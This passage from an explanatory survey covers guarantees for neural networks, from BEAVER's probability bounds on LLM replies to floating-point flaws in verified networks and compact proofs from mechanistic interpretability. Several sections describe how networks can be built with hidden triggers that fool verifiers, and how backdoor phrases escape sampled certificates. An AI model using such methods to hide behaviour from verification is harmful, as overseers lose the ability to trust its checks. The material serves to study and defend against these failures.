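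The same approach can certify whether a model answers questions correctly. *Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2024) generates prompts from a knowledge graph, a database that links entities such as drugs and diseases. One family of prompts asks which drug treats one disease but is unsafe for patients with another. The diseases are chosen at random, and their names and the wording vary between prompts. Each prompt includes text from which the model can work out the answer, sometimes in shuffled order and with irrelevant passages added. A reply counts as correct if it contains any accepted name of the right drug. The paper certifies models from a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 to GPT-4o on nine such medical families and on 50 sets of general questions. Larger models did better, and irrelevant passages and shuffling consistently made models do worse. The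 conference version, *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2026), presents the same kind of certificate as an alternative to fixed test sets.

### Bounding the replies to a single prompt

A language model usually chooses each token at random according to probabilities it has computed, so one prompt can lead to many replies. Sampling a few of them may miss a harmful one. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), also from Singh's group, uses the model's own probabilities instead of sampling. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and BEAVER adds up the reply probabilities separately for acceptable and unacceptable replies.

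Suppose a model must not reveal that a secret digit is 7. Its first token is "No" with probability 0.7, "7" with probability 0.2 and something else with probability 0.1. After "No" it stops with probability 0.9, so the complete reply "No", which is acceptable, has probability 0.63. After "7" it stops with probability 0.8, so the complete reply "7", which breaks the rule, has probability 0.16. The probability of an acceptable reply is therefore between 0.63 and 1 − 0.16 = 0.84. The remaining 0.21 belongs to replies that BEAVER hasn't yet explored. At each step it explores the most probable unfinished reply, which narrows the gap between the bounds. The bounds are deductive and hold whenever the search stops. Wadhwa and colleagues also prove that no other order of exploration resolves every reply above a chosen probability with fewer runs of the model.

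Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three properties. Depending on the property, a reply had to contain none of 3,294 email addresses from Enron's leaked correspondence, no code that a security checker would flag, or no text that a classifier would rate as toxic. They used 300 prompts per property, each combining an ordinary test request with instructions meant to provoke a bad reply. They call a prompt safe if the reply is acceptable with a probability of at least 90%, and risky otherwise.

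When BEAVER checked Llama-3.3-70B for toxic replies, it proved 279 prompts risky and 1 safe, and left 20 undecided. With the same limit on computation, a method that sampled replies and added up their exact probabilities proved only 34 risky. On average, BEAVER put the probability of a non-toxic reply between 2% and 24%, and the sampling method put it between 1% and 97%. BEAVER left a larger share of prompts undecided for code, between 40% and 54% depending on the model.

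BEAVER is thus much better at proving that a model behaves badly than that it behaves well. It can show that a prompt is risky by finding bad replies with a total probability above 10%, but to show that bad replies have a probability below one in a million, it would have to account for almost every reply the model could give. The number of possible replies grows exponentially with their length, and these experiments stopped at 16 or 32 tokens. The bounds also hold only when the model samples from its unmodified probabilities, and only people who can see those probabilities can compute them.

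Wadhwa and colleagues' bounds for each prompt are deductive, but they then drew statistical conclusions by treating the 300 prompts as a random sample from a larger distribution of requests and provocations. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in the email distribution are risky for each of the five models. For code, the figure is at least 27%. For toxicity, the lower bound ranges from 14% for Qwen3-4B to more than 80% for three of the models.

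### What trials without a failure can show

For all the sampling methods, n independent trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A model that fails on a fraction q of the prompts in some distribution passes all n trials with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, which falls below 5% once q exceeds about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the rate could still be 1%. The limit on the smoothing radius comes from the same calculation at 99.9% confidence, where the 3 becomes about 7.

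Sampling is good enough for common failures that do limited harm, but weak for rare and serious ones. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million takes three million trials without a failure, and a model that handles ten million requests a day could still fail ten times a day at that rate. If one failure could be catastrophic, the necessary number of trials quickly becomes impractical. Some researchers therefore try to estimate the probability of rare failures from a network's weights, without waiting for one to appear in a sample.

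More trials don't help if the failures lie outside the sampled distribution. Suppose someone has trained a model to misbehave whenever it sees a secret ten-token phrase. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a random ten-token string has about a 1 in 10⁴⁷ chance of matching it. A certificate based on random prefixes could correctly give a failure rate close to zero, even though someone who knows the phrase could make the model fail every time. The same problem arises without sabotage when users write prompts the certificate's designers didn't think of.

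Randomized smoothing avoids this problem within its radius. The defender generates the noise, so an attacker can't influence it, and the theorem turns an average over that noise into a claim about every nearby image. The certificates of bias and knowledge aren't backed by such a theorem. They bound average behaviour over a distribution of prompts, and anyone who can choose the prompt can pick one outside that distribution.

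### The five questions

| Guarantee | Object | Property | Inputs | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | Smoothed classifier | Same class after any change smaller than R | All images within R of a given image | Deductive theorem with a statistical estimate of p |
| Erase-and-check | Safety filter with erasure | Harmful prompt still flagged after additions | Harmful prompts that the filter catches, with limited additions | Deductive |
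| Bias and knowledge certificates | Language model | Acceptable reply with a probability inside an interval | A chosen distribution of prompts | Statistical |
| BEAVER | Language model with its original probabilities | Acceptable short reply with a probability inside an interval | One prompt | Deductive |

On the fifth question, who checked the guarantee, these methods do better than a verifier that reports only "holds". A reader can check the argument for erase-and-check in a minute. Someone with access to the models can repeat the sampling for the other certificates, and the code for the bias certificates and BEAVER is public. But repeating the calculation doesn't check the program that judges the replies. Wadhwa and colleagues accept that their guarantees depend on that program, and note that ordinary benchmarks depend on the same programs.

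## Verified networks that failed when run

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found exceptions to proofs that should have allowed none within their stated domain. They trained small image classifiers and used MIPVerify, a complete verifier, to prove local robustness around selected images. They then ran the networks, searched for images within the proven range that received a different class, and found them in 82 of 320 cases.

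The cause was a difference in rounding. MIPVerify turns a network into equations about real numbers and passes them to a solver, which rounds as it calculates. The software that runs the network rounds differently, and for some inputs this is enough to change the network's answer.

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers usually store numbers with a fixed count of significant digits and round after every operation. A computer that keeps three digits adds 1,000 and 1 and rounds the result, 1,001, to 1,000. If it then subtracts 1,000, it gets 0. If it instead subtracts 1,000 from 1,000 first and then adds 1, it gets 1. Double precision, a common format, keeps about 16 digits, so the same thing happens with 10¹⁷ in place of 1,000.

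A unit in a neural network may add up thousands of products, in an order set by the software to run fast on the hardware. There are more than 34 million ways to add ten numbers in pairs, and some parallel hardware doesn't add in the same order every time. Changing the order changes the rounding, which in most networks affects only the last few digits of the output. The difference matters if the output is extremely close to a limit, or if someone has built the network to amplify the difference.

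### Images at the edge of a proof

Jia and Rinard looked for outputs close to a limit. They started with an image that MIPVerify reported as robust and proceeded in three steps:

1. They darkened the image until MIPVerify still reported it as robust but would no longer do so if they reduced the brightness factor by another 10⁻⁷.
2. They used MIPVerify to find the permitted change that brought the network closest to a wrong answer. On the resulting image, the correct class should win by a margin about as small as the rounding error.
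3. They made random changes of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷ to the pixel values, kept those that reduced the margin, and stopped if the running network gave the wrong class.

They tried this on 32 handwritten digits and 32 small colour photographs, using five programs that compute the same type of layer in different ways. All five programs failed on some images. The worst was a fast method with larger rounding errors, which failed on 7 of the digits and 25 of the photographs. In 18 cases the third step was unnecessary because the running network already misclassified the image from the second step.

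Few ordinary pictures would land this close to the edge by chance, so the experiment is little evidence of how often such proofs fail in normal use. But people want robustness proofs mainly to protect against attackers, who can deliberately choose a picture that does.

CROWN, an incomplete verifier, was harder to exploit because its loose bounds happened to act as a safety margin. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original digits and for none of the darkened ones. Jia and Rinard therefore built a network specially for it. The total at one unit peaks at exactly zero, so in real arithmetic the unit always outputs zero, which is less than the constant 10⁻⁷ it is compared with. CROWN simplifies the network by multiplying several layers' weights together, and its bounds show the constant as always larger. When the network runs layer by layer, rounding lifts the unit's output above 10⁻⁷ on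 some inputs, which changes the class. This happened with all five programs.

### Networks built to fool a verifier

Jia and Rinard's first attack flips decisions that were already close. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built a network whose behaviour is completely different from what MIPVerify reports. It has one input x between 0 and 1. Its first units compute a value B, which equals 1 when x is at most 0.5 and falls to 0 as x rises further. The next unit computes

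C = max(0, ωB − ω + 1)

where ω is a huge number such as 10¹⁷. The network chooses class 1 when C is 1 and class 2 when C is 0.

For x = 0.25, B is 1. C is then 1 if the program adds the 1 after the two large numbers cancel, but 0 if it adds the 1 earlier, because rounding removes it. For x = 0.75, C is 0 in any order. A verifier that rounds away the 1 therefore concludes that every input belongs to class 2, although half of them belong to class 1 when the network runs. Zombori and colleagues tried 8,500 combinations of ω and the slope of B, with three different solvers behind MIPVerify, and MIPVerify gave the wrong answer every time.

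They then used this unit as a hidden switch in a classifier of handwritten digits. If the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the network adds one to its answer, so a 3 becomes a 4. That pixel is black in every picture in the collection, so ordinary tests never trigger the switch. MIPVerify checked all changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, which include the trigger. It reported that an attacker could cause an error on 4.38% of the test images, the same figure as for the original network, although the correct figure for the altered network was 100%.

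A weight of 10¹⁷ is easy to spot, but Zombori and colleagues could replace it with a product of ordinary-looking weights spread over 20 or 50 layers. Their defence is to change every weight at random by up to one part in a billion. The two large numbers no longer cancel, so either the switch stops working or the verifier can detect it. When they did this to the digit classifier and the switch still worked, MIPVerify detected the problem on 98.3% of test images. The change did not affect accuracy. The defence takes little computation, but Zombori and colleagues offer it only against their own attack and expect that other attacks are possible.

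Their attack relies on a solver error, so a verifier that accounts for its own rounding would avoid it. Szász and colleagues later attacked these more careful verifiers with networks that behave well in theory and in some deployments but switch their classes in others. A unit that outputs 1 on one machine and 0 on another can in principle trigger the switch. Szász and colleagues report that these networks provably mislead every sound verifier they know of.

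### Bugs in verifiers

Verifiers also contain ordinary programming errors, which are hard to notice because nobody knows the right answers for the hardest problems. In the 2023 verification competition, the Marabou team claimed proofs for every instance in a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image classifier. No other tool could find a counterexample, but the claims later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

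In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) tested verifiers on networks they had trained to contain counterexamples. They trained each network to misclassify a few inputs chosen in advance and to correctly classify any nearby input that a standard attack could find. They kept only the counterexamples that strong attacks still missed, which left 206 in 26 small networks. A verifier that reports a proof for any of these instances has a bug.

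Three verifiers reported false proofs. The 2023 version of Marabou reported 29, including 19 on vision transformers and 10 on a network that uses tanh instead of ReLU. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each reported up to 10, depending on their settings, all on networks with average pooling, which replaces small blocks of values with their averages. Both verifiers use the same library to compute bounds, and the library calculated them as if the distance between neighbouring blocks always equalled their width. Its developers have since fixed the error. The cause of Marabou's errors remains unknown.

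Two verifiers made the same mistake because they shared code, so agreement between verifiers is weaker evidence than it looks unless they are independent. A clean result on SoundnessBench is also limited evidence, because a verifier can pass by running out of time. PyRAT produced no false proofs, but it also found none of the counterexamples.

### How the competition settles disputes

SoundnessBench has since become part of the annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a version in which every instance has a counterexample. The organizers don't know the correct answers for most other benchmarks, so they need rules for cases where tools disagree.

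In 2026 a correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 150, so answering raised a tool's expected score only if its chance of being wrong was below one in 16. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a valid counterexample. A false proof is therefore penalized only if some tool finds a counterexample, and otherwise it earns 10 points.

Rounding makes it hard to say which counterexamples are valid. In earlier years the organizers accepted counterexamples that came within a small tolerance of breaking a property. Suppose a score must stay below 1,500 and its true maximum is 1,499.99995. The property holds, but with a tolerance of 0.0001, an input that produced that score would be accepted as a counterexample. One tool could then prove the property while another refuted it, and both would count as correct.

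Under the new procedure, described by Ladner and colleagues, the organizers run each counterexample on the type of processor the tool's team chose, with fixed software versions. The input must lie exactly within the declared domain. If the output violates the property without any tolerance, the counterexample is correct and any tool that claimed a proof loses points. If the output counts as a violation only with a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still earns full points, but tools that claimed a proof aren't penalized.

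They call this a compromise because the reference program rounds too, so it may miss a real violation very close to the limit, and its verdict might change on a different machine. Specifying the software makes the verdicts reproducible, but validity still depends on that software. The rule avoids penalizing tools for tiny rounding differences, and it prevents a property that holds from being officially judged to fail because of the tolerance. In the example above, both tools would still earn 10 points.

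### Proofs that a separate program can check

A proof certificate lets people trust a small checker instead of a large verifier. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) adds certificates to Marabou, which splits ReLUs into cases as Reluplex does. One of its examples is a network with two inputs, x₁ between 2 and 3 and x₂ between −1 and 1. It computes f₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and then y = ReLU(−2f₁). The claim is that y never reaches 0.25. The proof is a tree with three endings:

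- If the first ReLU is inactive, x₁ − x₂ is at most 0. But it is at least 2 − 1 = 1.
- If the first is active and the second inactive, y is 0, which is below 0.25.
- If both are active, −2(x₁ − x₂) is at least 0. But it is at most −2.

For each case it rules out, Marabou records which multiples of the network's equations add up to the contradiction. The checker repeats this arithmetic and confirms that the cases cover every possibility, which is much simpler than finding the proof. If a check fails, the user gets a warning, and a slower solver with reliable arithmetic can redo that case.

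The main drawback of proof production is the size of the proofs. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the number of splits, and therefore the size of the proof, can grow exponentially with the number of units, and that even small networks may need a lot of memory. A general method for producing short proofs would settle whether NP equals coNP, a famous open problem in computer science, so such a method may not exist. According to *Marabou 2.0* (2024), proof production also worked with only some of Marabou's features.

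The checker has to be reliable as well. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that programmers who write the checker in a functional language can also prove that it is sound. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) applies this approach to a checker for Marabou's proof trees.

An exact checker would reject a false proof about Zombori and colleagues' network, because that proof is wrong even in real arithmetic. It wouldn't catch the failures in Szász and colleagues' networks, where the proof is correct but the deployed program doesn't behave as the proof describes.

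### Proofs about the arithmetic itself

A proof must account for rounding to cover the deployed program. Some solvers can reason about rounded numbers exactly, but Jia and Rinard report that practical verifiers avoided this because it is too slow. A faster method is to compute a lower and an upper bound for every value and round them outwards, so that the true result lies between them. Some incomplete verifiers did this by 2020, but their bounds assume a particular way of computing each layer. Using a faster algorithm or a less precise number format can invalidate the proof, so Jia and Rinard ask developers to state which implementations their results cover.

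Another option is to change the network so that rounding errors can't affect it. Suppose every value that enters a layer is a multiple of 1/8 and every weight is a multiple of 1/4. Every exact total is then a multiple of 1/32. If the accumulated error is below 1/64, rounding the computed total to the nearest multiple of 1/32 recovers the exact total. The resulting network is coarser and has to be retrained, and Jia and Rinard noted in 2020 that there was little research on training and verifying such networks.

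Engineers could also define the network in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs in which a small core program checks every step. People would then have to trust much less software. But the proof would apply to the deployed network only if the definition reproduced the deployed program's number format and order of addition, and checking millions of rounded operations one by one is slow.

Proving robustness to changes of 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999, to leave room for rounding error, still gives no guarantee, according to Jia and Rinard. A network can make the effect of rounding arbitrarily large, they argue.

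### Can bounds cover the hardware of a large model?

For an ordinary small network, a proof that treats rounded numbers as real ones is good evidence about the running program, though not a guarantee. Hatfield-Dodds thinks the conclusions of such a proof are "completely irrelevant", which goes too far for these networks. When Zombori and colleagues changed every weight in their original digit classifier by up to one part in a thousand, the measured share of images at risk only moved from 4.38% to 4.37%.

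The disagreement is sharper for large models. In an online discussion, Hatfield-Dodds predicted that variation between graphics processors and number formats would prevent useful bounds. Steve Omohundro, who advocates provably safe AI, replied that a proof can use intervals guaranteed to contain the actual values, without simulating the hardware, and show that the output interval doesn't overlap the unsafe region. He saw no barrier in principle, because number formats are precisely defined.

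A commenter answered that for a model like the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3, running on 8-bit numbers, the intervals would grow until the bounds were too wide to prove anything. Suppose each unit adds 1,000 inputs with weights of 0.03 or −0.03, and each input may be off by 10⁻⁷. In the worst case all the errors add up, and the total is off by 30 times as much. After five such layers the possible error is about 2.4, which may be larger than the difference between two answers. If the errors are random and independent, they mostly cancel, and the typical error stays near 10⁻⁷.

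Omohundro agreed that simple intervals can be far too wide. For x between 0 and 1, they give x − x a range of −1 to 1, although it is always 0. Better methods track how values depend on each other or split the inputs into smaller ranges, and he expected advanced AI theorem provers to find tight bounds. He also acknowledged that bounding large networks directly might not be fruitful, and said his own approach was to have the AI write a simpler program and a proof that the program is safe. The commenter replied that tracking dependencies would help, but doubted that it could help much without an explosion in computing time.

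The commenter seems right about current large models, since nobody in the exchange pointed to a useful bound for one. He proposes assuming instead that rounding errors behave randomly. That is reasonable for a network from a trusted source, but it turns a deductive guarantee into a heuristic one. The assumption also fails for networks like those of Zombori and Szász, whose designers chose the weights so that the errors would not be random.

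### What a proof report should state

Anyone who publishes a proof about a network should give readers enough information to tell whether it applies to the program they run:

- the exact network file, and any conversion or simplification before the proof;
- the number format, software version, hardware and order of operations that the proof covers, or a plain statement that it assumes real numbers;
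- the margin by which the property holds, since a bound on rounding error can extend the proof to the deployed program only if the margin is larger;
- the verifier's version and settings, and whether its own arithmetic is exact, rounded outwards or simply rounded;
- the proof certificate, if there is one, and the program that checked it;
- who supplied the weights, because a small margin for rounding may be enough for an honest network and useless against a malicious one.

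## Proving the accuracy of a small transformer from its mechanism

Reluplex and its successors use a network's equations but no knowledge of what the network has learned to do. Someone who knows how a network works might be able to write a much shorter proof, just as someone who can see inside a bicycle lock doesn't have to try every combination. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what algorithm a network runs by examining its weights and the values it computes along the way.

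In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested whether knowing how a network works shortens proofs about its performance. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to output the largest of K numbers. They then worked out how the networks do this and used the explanation to prove lower bounds on their accuracy.

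### The task and the network

In the main experiment, K is 4. The input is a sequence of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, and the output is one of the same 64 numbers. Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random seeds, each on fewer than 2.5% of the 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. On average, the networks are right on 99.92% of all inputs.

These transformers are far simpler than a language model. Each has about 8,300 weights, a single layer and no ReLUs. It represents every number as a list of 32 values and then uses attention, the operation that gives transformers their power, to combine the four lists. Each position i gets an attention score sᵢ, which depends mainly on the number at that position and on the last number in the sequence. The network converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

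wᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + e^(s₃) + e^(s₄))

Each number contributes 64 values, one for every possible answer, and the network averages these contributions using the attention weights. The last number also makes a contribution that bypasses attention. The network outputs the answer with the highest total.

### How the networks find the largest number

Gross and colleagues studied one network in detail and then confirmed the explanation with measurements on all 151. Attention favours larger numbers: the attention score rises by about 1.24 each time a number goes up by one, so 50 gets about 3.4 times the weight of 49. The last number in the sequence hardly affects this. The network then copies what it attends to, since each number mainly raises its own total as the answer, on average by about 22 points more than it raises another answer's.

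In the sequence 10, 20, 50, 30, nearly all the attention goes to 50, which scores well above the other numbers. The sequence 49, 49, 50, 49 is harder because the single 50 gets about 53% of the attention and the three 49s share the other 47%. With the average values above, 50 scores only about 1.5 points higher than 49, so a small effect elsewhere in the network could change the answer.

The explanation isn't exact. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about 0.01% of sequences. The order of the numbers has a slight effect on attention, and removing this effect left the average accuracy practically unchanged. The direct contribution of the last number is also small.

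### From 16.8 million inputs to 179,000 cases

Each proof consists of a program that computes a number from a network's weights and a theorem that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy. The theorem covers every network of this design, so it needs to be proved only once. Running the program on a particular network then proves a lower bound on that network's accuracy. Gross and colleagues measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs.

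The brute-force program runs the network on every input and counts the right answers. This gives the exact accuracy and takes an estimated 2⁴⁷ operations. That estimate looks too high, because one run of a network this small should take fewer than 100,000 operations, which would give a total of about 2⁴⁰.

A shorter proof relies on a property of attention that needs only a few lines of algebra if we ignore the order of the numbers. Take the sequence 10, 20, 50, 30 and any wrong answer, such as 49. For the number at position i, let vᵢ be the amount by which its contribution favours 49 over 50, and let d be the same quantity for the direct contribution. The network prefers 50 to 49 if

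w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + w₃v₃ + w₄v₄ + d < 0

Multiplying by the sum of the four exponentials, which is positive, gives

e^(s₁)(v₁ + d) + e^(s₂)(v₂ + d) + e^(s₃)(v₃ + d) + e^(s₄)(v₄ + d) < 0

Each number now has its own term, which we can write as T(10), T(20), T(50) and T(30). Suppose the network prefers 50 on the sequences 10, 10, 50, 30 and 20, 20, 50, 30. Then

2T(10) + T(50) + T(30) < 0

2T(20) + T(50) + T(30) < 0

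Adding these inequalities and halving the result gives T(10) + T(20) + T(50) + T(30) < 0. The network therefore also gives 50 the higher score on the original sequence, and the program can prove this without running the network on that sequence.

The same argument works for every wrong answer, so it is enough to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other, which may be repeated. The full theorem also accounts for order by assuming the least favourable arrangement. That leaves about 179,000 cases. The program computes the contributions and attention scores once and reuses them for every case, which reduces the total to about 34 million operations.

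Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the computation it requires grows with the cube of the number of possible values, here 64. It proves an average accuracy of at least 95.3%. This bound is 4.6 percentage points below the true accuracy because the program's worst-case assumptions keep it from verifying some sequences that the networks mostly get right.

### Cheaper proofs with looser bounds

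A proof can be shorter still if it doesn't consider every combination of largest, last and other number. Gross and colleagues call these proofs subcubic. Since attention gives very little weight to numbers well below the largest, the program can group them together and assume the worst case for the group. It counts a sequence as a failure if another number is too close to the largest for this to work.

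This rule alone can greatly reduce the accuracy a program can prove. Only 67% of sequences contain no number that is one to six less than their largest, so a program that proved nothing about the others could not prove an accuracy above 67%, even if it proved the model correct on every sequence in that 67%.

The program also saves work by finding the worst case of each part of the network separately, but those worst cases may not occur on the same input. Suppose one part contributes 0 if the last number is 7 and 10 if it is 8, while another contributes between 9 and 11 for 7 and between −1 and 1 for 8. The total is always at least 9, but adding the separate minimums, 0 and −1, gives a bound of −1. Moving the second part's average for each last number, 10 for 7 and 0 for 8, into the first part fixes this. The first part is then 10 in both cases and the rest of the second part is at least −1,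 so the bound becomes 9. In the subcubic proof, this rearrangement doubles the accuracy bound.

The table shows averages over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (estimate) | 99.9% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Subcubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Subcubic without the rearrangement | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Subcubic with simplified attention scores | 2²² | 67.5% |
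| Subcubic with simplified attention scores and direct contribution, and the cheapest error bounds | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

The savings matter more for longer sequences. For K = 20, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof takes less than two minutes and proves an average accuracy of 88.4%. It proves 94.1% for K = 5 and 91.4% for K = 10. Gross and colleagues also checked the method on 604 networks besides the original 151, including some that choose among 128 values instead of 64.

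### Measuring understanding

The study compares 102 proof strategies: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 subcubic variants. Gross and colleagues used them to look for a relation between short proofs and understanding, and another between accurate explanations and tight bounds.

One measure of how much a proof leaves unexplained is the number of values it has to look up because the explanation of the model's mechanism doesn't supply them. Brute force needs 64 scores for each of the 64⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ values. The cubic proof needs about 2¹⁴, and the subcubic proofs need between 2¹² and 2¹³. So shorter proofs tend to leave less unexplained.

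This relation is partly built into the measure, because a proof that looks up more values must perform more operations. It also does not hold among all the subcubic proofs. The one with simplified attention scores leaves about half as much unexplained as the basic version, but takes about twice as many operations and proves a slightly lower accuracy. Its advantage would appear only in larger networks.

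Gross and colleagues also offer qualitative evidence. The copying step was the part of the proof they couldn't shorten, and they also don't know how the weights produce copying so efficiently. They also learned from the proofs that the direct contribution can't depend much on the last number, because replacing that contribution with its average over all possible last numbers barely changed the bound.

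The relation between accurate explanations and tight bounds is better supported, because accuracy is measured from the weights rather than from the proof. According to the explanation, an attention score depends only on the size of the number being attended to. If that were exactly true, the 64-by-64 table of scores would be the product of one column and one row. Singular value decomposition, a standard method, splits any table into a sum of such products. In these networks, the largest product is on average about 620 times the size of the second largest, and a higher ratio means that the network fits the explanation better.

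They also get tighter bounds from the same type of proof. In the group with the clearest trend, the fitted bound rises from about 54% of the true accuracy at a ratio of 500 to 59% at a ratio of 750. The ratio accounts for 41% of the variation in that group, and for 22% to 42% in the networks with larger K or more possible values. These correlations are moderate and come from a toy task, but they go in the predicted direction.

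The relation reverses across different types of proof, where those that use more of the explanation give looser bounds. Gross and colleagues attribute this to compression. A simpler description of the network leaves out more detail, and the proof has to assume the worst case for the missing detail.

### Why small errors become large ones

The table of attention scores is the product of four weight matrices. Multiplying them is feasible for 64 possible values but takes a lot of computation for a large vocabulary. A shorter proof could replace each matrix with a simple approximation and bound the error. When Gross and colleagues tried this, the errors in the individual matrices were small and had little effect on the scores, but the error bound they could prove was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. The resulting accuracy bound was vacuous, meaning too low to be informative.

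As with rounding errors in a large model, the worst case is far larger than the typical one. Suppose the matrices are 32 values wide and every error is 0.1 or −0.1. Each entry in the product of the four error matrices is then a sum of 32³ = 32,768 terms of 0.0001 or −0.0001. With random signs, the terms typically add up to about 0.02, which is negligible next to the difference of 1.24 between neighbouring numbers. If the signs are all the same, they add up to about 3.3, enough to reverse the order of attention. A proof has to allow for 3.3 unless it rules that case out, and the obvious way to do so is to multiply the matrices, which the shorter proof was meant to avoid.

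Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short explanation of why small random errors fail to build up from one part of a network to the next, a problem they call compounding structureless noise. If so, the problem would remain even if researchers understood every pattern in the network. They suggest accepting heuristic guarantees about typical errors instead. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their work, proposes something similar in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*.

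### Modular addition and ReLUs

The networks in this study have no ReLUs, but language models contain layers of ReLUs or similar units. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied transformers with 512 ReLUs trained to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. For example, the right answer for 40 and 30 is 11.

Earlier researchers had found that such networks represent numbers as positions on a circle, so that adding numbers amounts to adding angles. They had also found that the ReLU layer doubles an angle, but they knew this only from running the layer on every input. Yip and colleagues explain how it does so. Each ReLU contributes the area of one rectangle under a curve, and together the rectangles approximate an integral:

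∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

Here a and b are the inputs, c is a possible answer, k is one of a few frequencies the network uses, and φ runs from −π to π. The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer.

This explanation makes a short proof possible. Yip and colleagues focus on the part of the ReLU that bends, since the rest is linear and easy to handle. The slope of the curve for that part never exceeds 2, so the widths and positions of the rectangles limit how far their total area can be from the integral. The program can compute this limit from the weights without running the network on any of the 59² = 3,481 inputs.

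For the four frequencies in the main network, the proved error is between 48% and 70% of the integral's average size, while the measured error is between 3% and 5%. The proof assumes that the errors of all the rectangles add up. In reality, an error where the rectangles overlap can partly cancel an error where they leave a gap, but Yip and colleagues didn't know how to calculate this cancellation efficiently. Because the bounds are below 100%, they are informative about how well the integral describes the layer, but they don't give a minimum accuracy for the network.

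Yip and colleagues repeated the analysis on 151 networks. In 100 of them, every ReLU used the same main frequency for its input and output, as the explanation requires. Within those 100 networks, the measured error was below 10% for 295 of the 358 combinations of network and frequency. The median proved error bound for those 295 combinations was 40%.

### A proof that separates two explanations

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used compact proofs to judge competing explanations of the same networks. The networks' task is to combine two rearrangements of five objects, for example swapping the first two and then moving the last to the front. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 possible inputs. Two earlier research teams had given different explanations of how networks solve this task, and Wu and colleagues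 proposed a third that combines parts of both.

Their proof has four steps:

1. Use the explanation to build an idealized network that follows it exactly.
2. Calculate the margin by which the idealized network prefers the right answer.
3. Bound how far the trained network's scores can differ from the idealized ones.
4. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than this difference.

The trained network must be right on every input counted in the last step. According to the new explanation, the idealized network treats all inputs symmetrically, so running it once gives its margin for all 14,400.

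Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. Using the new explanation, they proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them, but for about half the proven lower bound was close to 0%. The proofs took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force. One of the earlier explanations, which groups rearrangements into sets called cosets, gave a vacuous bound for every network.

By inspecting the weights, Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks without a useful bound departed from the new explanation. Among the 55 networks without such departures, the average bound was 91.7%. They also repeated an earlier experiment in which researchers had changed values inside a network to test the coset explanation. They chose a network for which that explanation could not be correct, and the results still appeared to support it. The experiment would therefore not have exposed the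 error, whereas the proof based on the coset explanation gave no useful bound.

More recently, *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes three idealized networks for the toy task of modular addition, with weights that follow square or cosine waves, and proves that they almost surely reach perfect accuracy as the number of hidden units grows without limit. This establishes that the algorithm works, but a guarantee for a trained network of finite size would require a further bound, like the one in Wu and colleagues' third step.

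### Does proof length measure understanding?

A proof's length can plausibly indicate understanding only when considered together with the tightness of its bound. The shortest proof shows only that accuracy is at least 0%, which requires no understanding. But if two proofs give the same bound, the shorter one should reflect a better explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to judge both the accuracy and the simplicity of an explanation.

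Even then, the result depends on the skill of whoever writes the proof. An algebraic rearrangement raised the subcubic bound from 34.9% to 70.2%. Knowing that some parts of the network barely vary suggests where to use it, but a researcher could know that and still not find the rearrangement. Wu and colleagues concede that a poor bound is only weak evidence against an explanation, though a tight bound is strong evidence for it. They think the coset explanation contains real insights and that some of their own worst-case assumptions may have been unnecessarily harsh.

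The measure also leaves out the general theorem, which is part of the proof. Gross and colleagues count only the program's operations because, they argue, any reasonable theorem is much shorter than the list of a model's weights. That is true of a large language model, but less obvious for a network with 8,300 weights and a theorem that takes many pages to prove. The same theorem does, however, apply to all 151 networks.

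Structureless noise raises a deeper problem. A researcher might know the algorithm a network runs and have found empirically that the remaining errors are harmless. If there is no short proof that they are harmless, the measure counts the researcher's understanding as incomplete. Gross and colleagues accept this, and argue that the difficulties in writing proofs are difficulties in understanding networks. They are partly right, since the researcher can't explain why the errors stay small. But if the errors stay small only because thousands of unrelated terms happen to cancel, there may be nothing more to understand. The measure would then give a good explanation a low score because it isn't a proof.

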